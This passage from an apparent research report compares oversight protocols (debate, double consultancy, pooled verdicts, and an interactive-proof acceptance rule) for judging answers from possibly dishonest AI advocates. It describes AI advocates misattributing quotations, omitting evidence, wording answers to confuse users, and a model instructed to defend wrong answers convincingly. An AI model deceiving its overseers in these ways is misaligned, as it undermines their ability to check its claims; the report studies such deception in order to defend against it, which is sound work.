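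A judge in double consultancy is right in the 60% of cases with a decisive passage and in half of the rest, for an accuracy of 80%. A judge in ordinary consultancy can match this by rejecting every consultant who lacks a decisive passage, but has to know that the lack of one is suspicious. In double consultancy the judge can simply compare the evidence, so the second argument partly makes up for the judge's lack of knowledge about the source.

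In double consultancy, neither advocate can rebut the other. If a dishonest advocate attributes the narrator's words to Paul, the honest advocate cannot point this out and may never mention the passage. Debate should therefore work better when an advocate misdescribes a quotation, while double consultancy may be enough when an advocate omits something the other would naturally include.

Recchia and colleagues tested a related idea with 192 online participants, who answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them first read arguments that the model had generated for both answers, then talked to it freely. Reading the arguments first did not improve accuracy overall, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

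That is where a supervisor most needs help, but a benefit limited to a quarter of the questions can easily disappear in the average. A gain of nine points on those questions would be cancelled by a loss of three points on the others. The overall gain may also have been too small to detect, so the result doesn't show that such a loss occurred. The participants had no hidden source or verified quotations, so the effect could differ when both arguments contain real evidence.

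### More judges, or fewer verdicts

Pooling verdicts from several human judges can reduce errors without changing the advocate or the source. Khan and colleagues collected four to eight verdicts on each question in each protocol. The most successful methods gave more weight to confident verdicts, for example by adding up the judges' confidence in each answer and choosing the answer with the larger total. These methods raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and also helped in consultancy.

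The improvement in consultancy may overstate what a group could achieve with one AI system. Khan and colleagues assigned the advocate's answer separately for each verdict, so a pool could include both judges who had heard an honest advocate and judges who had heard a dishonest one. If every judge read the same dishonest case, pooling could correct lapses of attention but could not provide a passage that none of them had seen.

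A supervisor can also leave doubtful questions undecided. In static debate, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% on the 65% of questions that remained. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold. Discarding uncertain verdicts helps less when the advocate has made the judge confident in a wrong answer.

### Checks that decide acceptance

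*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) proposes a stricter way to question a single AI system. It borrows from *interactive proofs*, which computer scientists use to study how a powerful but untrusted party can convince a weaker one that a claim is true. The user asks for details, checks them, and counts only passed checks towards acceptance.

The main example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The user turns this claim into a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the schedule has a conflict, it breaks at least one requirement. With J requirements, a check chosen at random therefore catches the problem with probability at least 1/J, however convincing the AI system's replies are. The review works like this:

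1. Before starting, the user chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and a maximum number of rounds. The evidence value M starts at 1.
2. In each round, the user chooses a check. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes it when the user carries it out correctly, and c a lower limit on the chance that the user does so.
3. If the claim fails, the user rejects it. If it passes, the user divides M by 1 − c(1 − q), which is the highest chance that a false claim would pass after allowing for human error.
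4. The user accepts when M reaches 1/δ. If the rounds run out first, the user rejects the claim.

If a claim is false, M cannot rise on average. Passing raises M, but failing ends the review, and the size of the increase exactly balances the highest possible chance of passing. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So with δ = 5%, the user accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, even if the AI system adapts its answers based on earlier questions.

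How many checks this takes depends on how likely each one is to catch a false claim. With δ = 5% and a user who makes no mistakes, the numbers are:

| Chance that one check catches a false claim | Passed checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 40 | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

Long reviews also increase the risk of rejecting a true claim, because one mistake by the user or one inadequate answer can lead to rejection. Suppose the AI system always answers adequately and the user carries out each check correctly 99% of the time. With five checks, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least about 95%. If each check has only a 1 in 100 chance of catching a false claim, the user needs 302 checks, and this minimum falls to about 5%.

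The guarantee against false claims holds even if the AI system is dishonest, but only if the values for q and c are reliable. They must hold after any possible conversation, including one in which the system words accurate answers so confusingly that the user makes mistakes, so an average success rate from an experiment would not be enough. The paper does not test whether people can meet these conditions.

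Its experiments use language models on both sides, without the acceptance rule. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, or 9% when Sonnet was told to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model. When Sonnet gave its own answers instead, Haiku accepted 67% of the right initial answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, the figures were 25% and 32%, so right answers were no longer more likely to be accepted. Questioning alone is therefore not enough if the verifier cannot check the replies.

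### Applying the rule to quotations

The paper does not discuss verified quotations, but under its rule they would count for little. If a dishonest advocate can nearly always find a real passage that seems to support its answer, q is close to 1, and each verified quotation barely raises M.

A more useful check would be to look for evidence against the answer. Suppose the judge divides a story into 40 sections, and the advocate claims that none of them contradicts its answer. The judge then reads sections at random. If only one section contradicts a wrong answer, the judge has to read 38 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of finding it, and must also recognise the contradiction without having read the rest. If ten sections contradict the answer, reading ten at random gives the judge a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. The judge cannot tell from the advocate's quotations how many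 sections contradict the answer.
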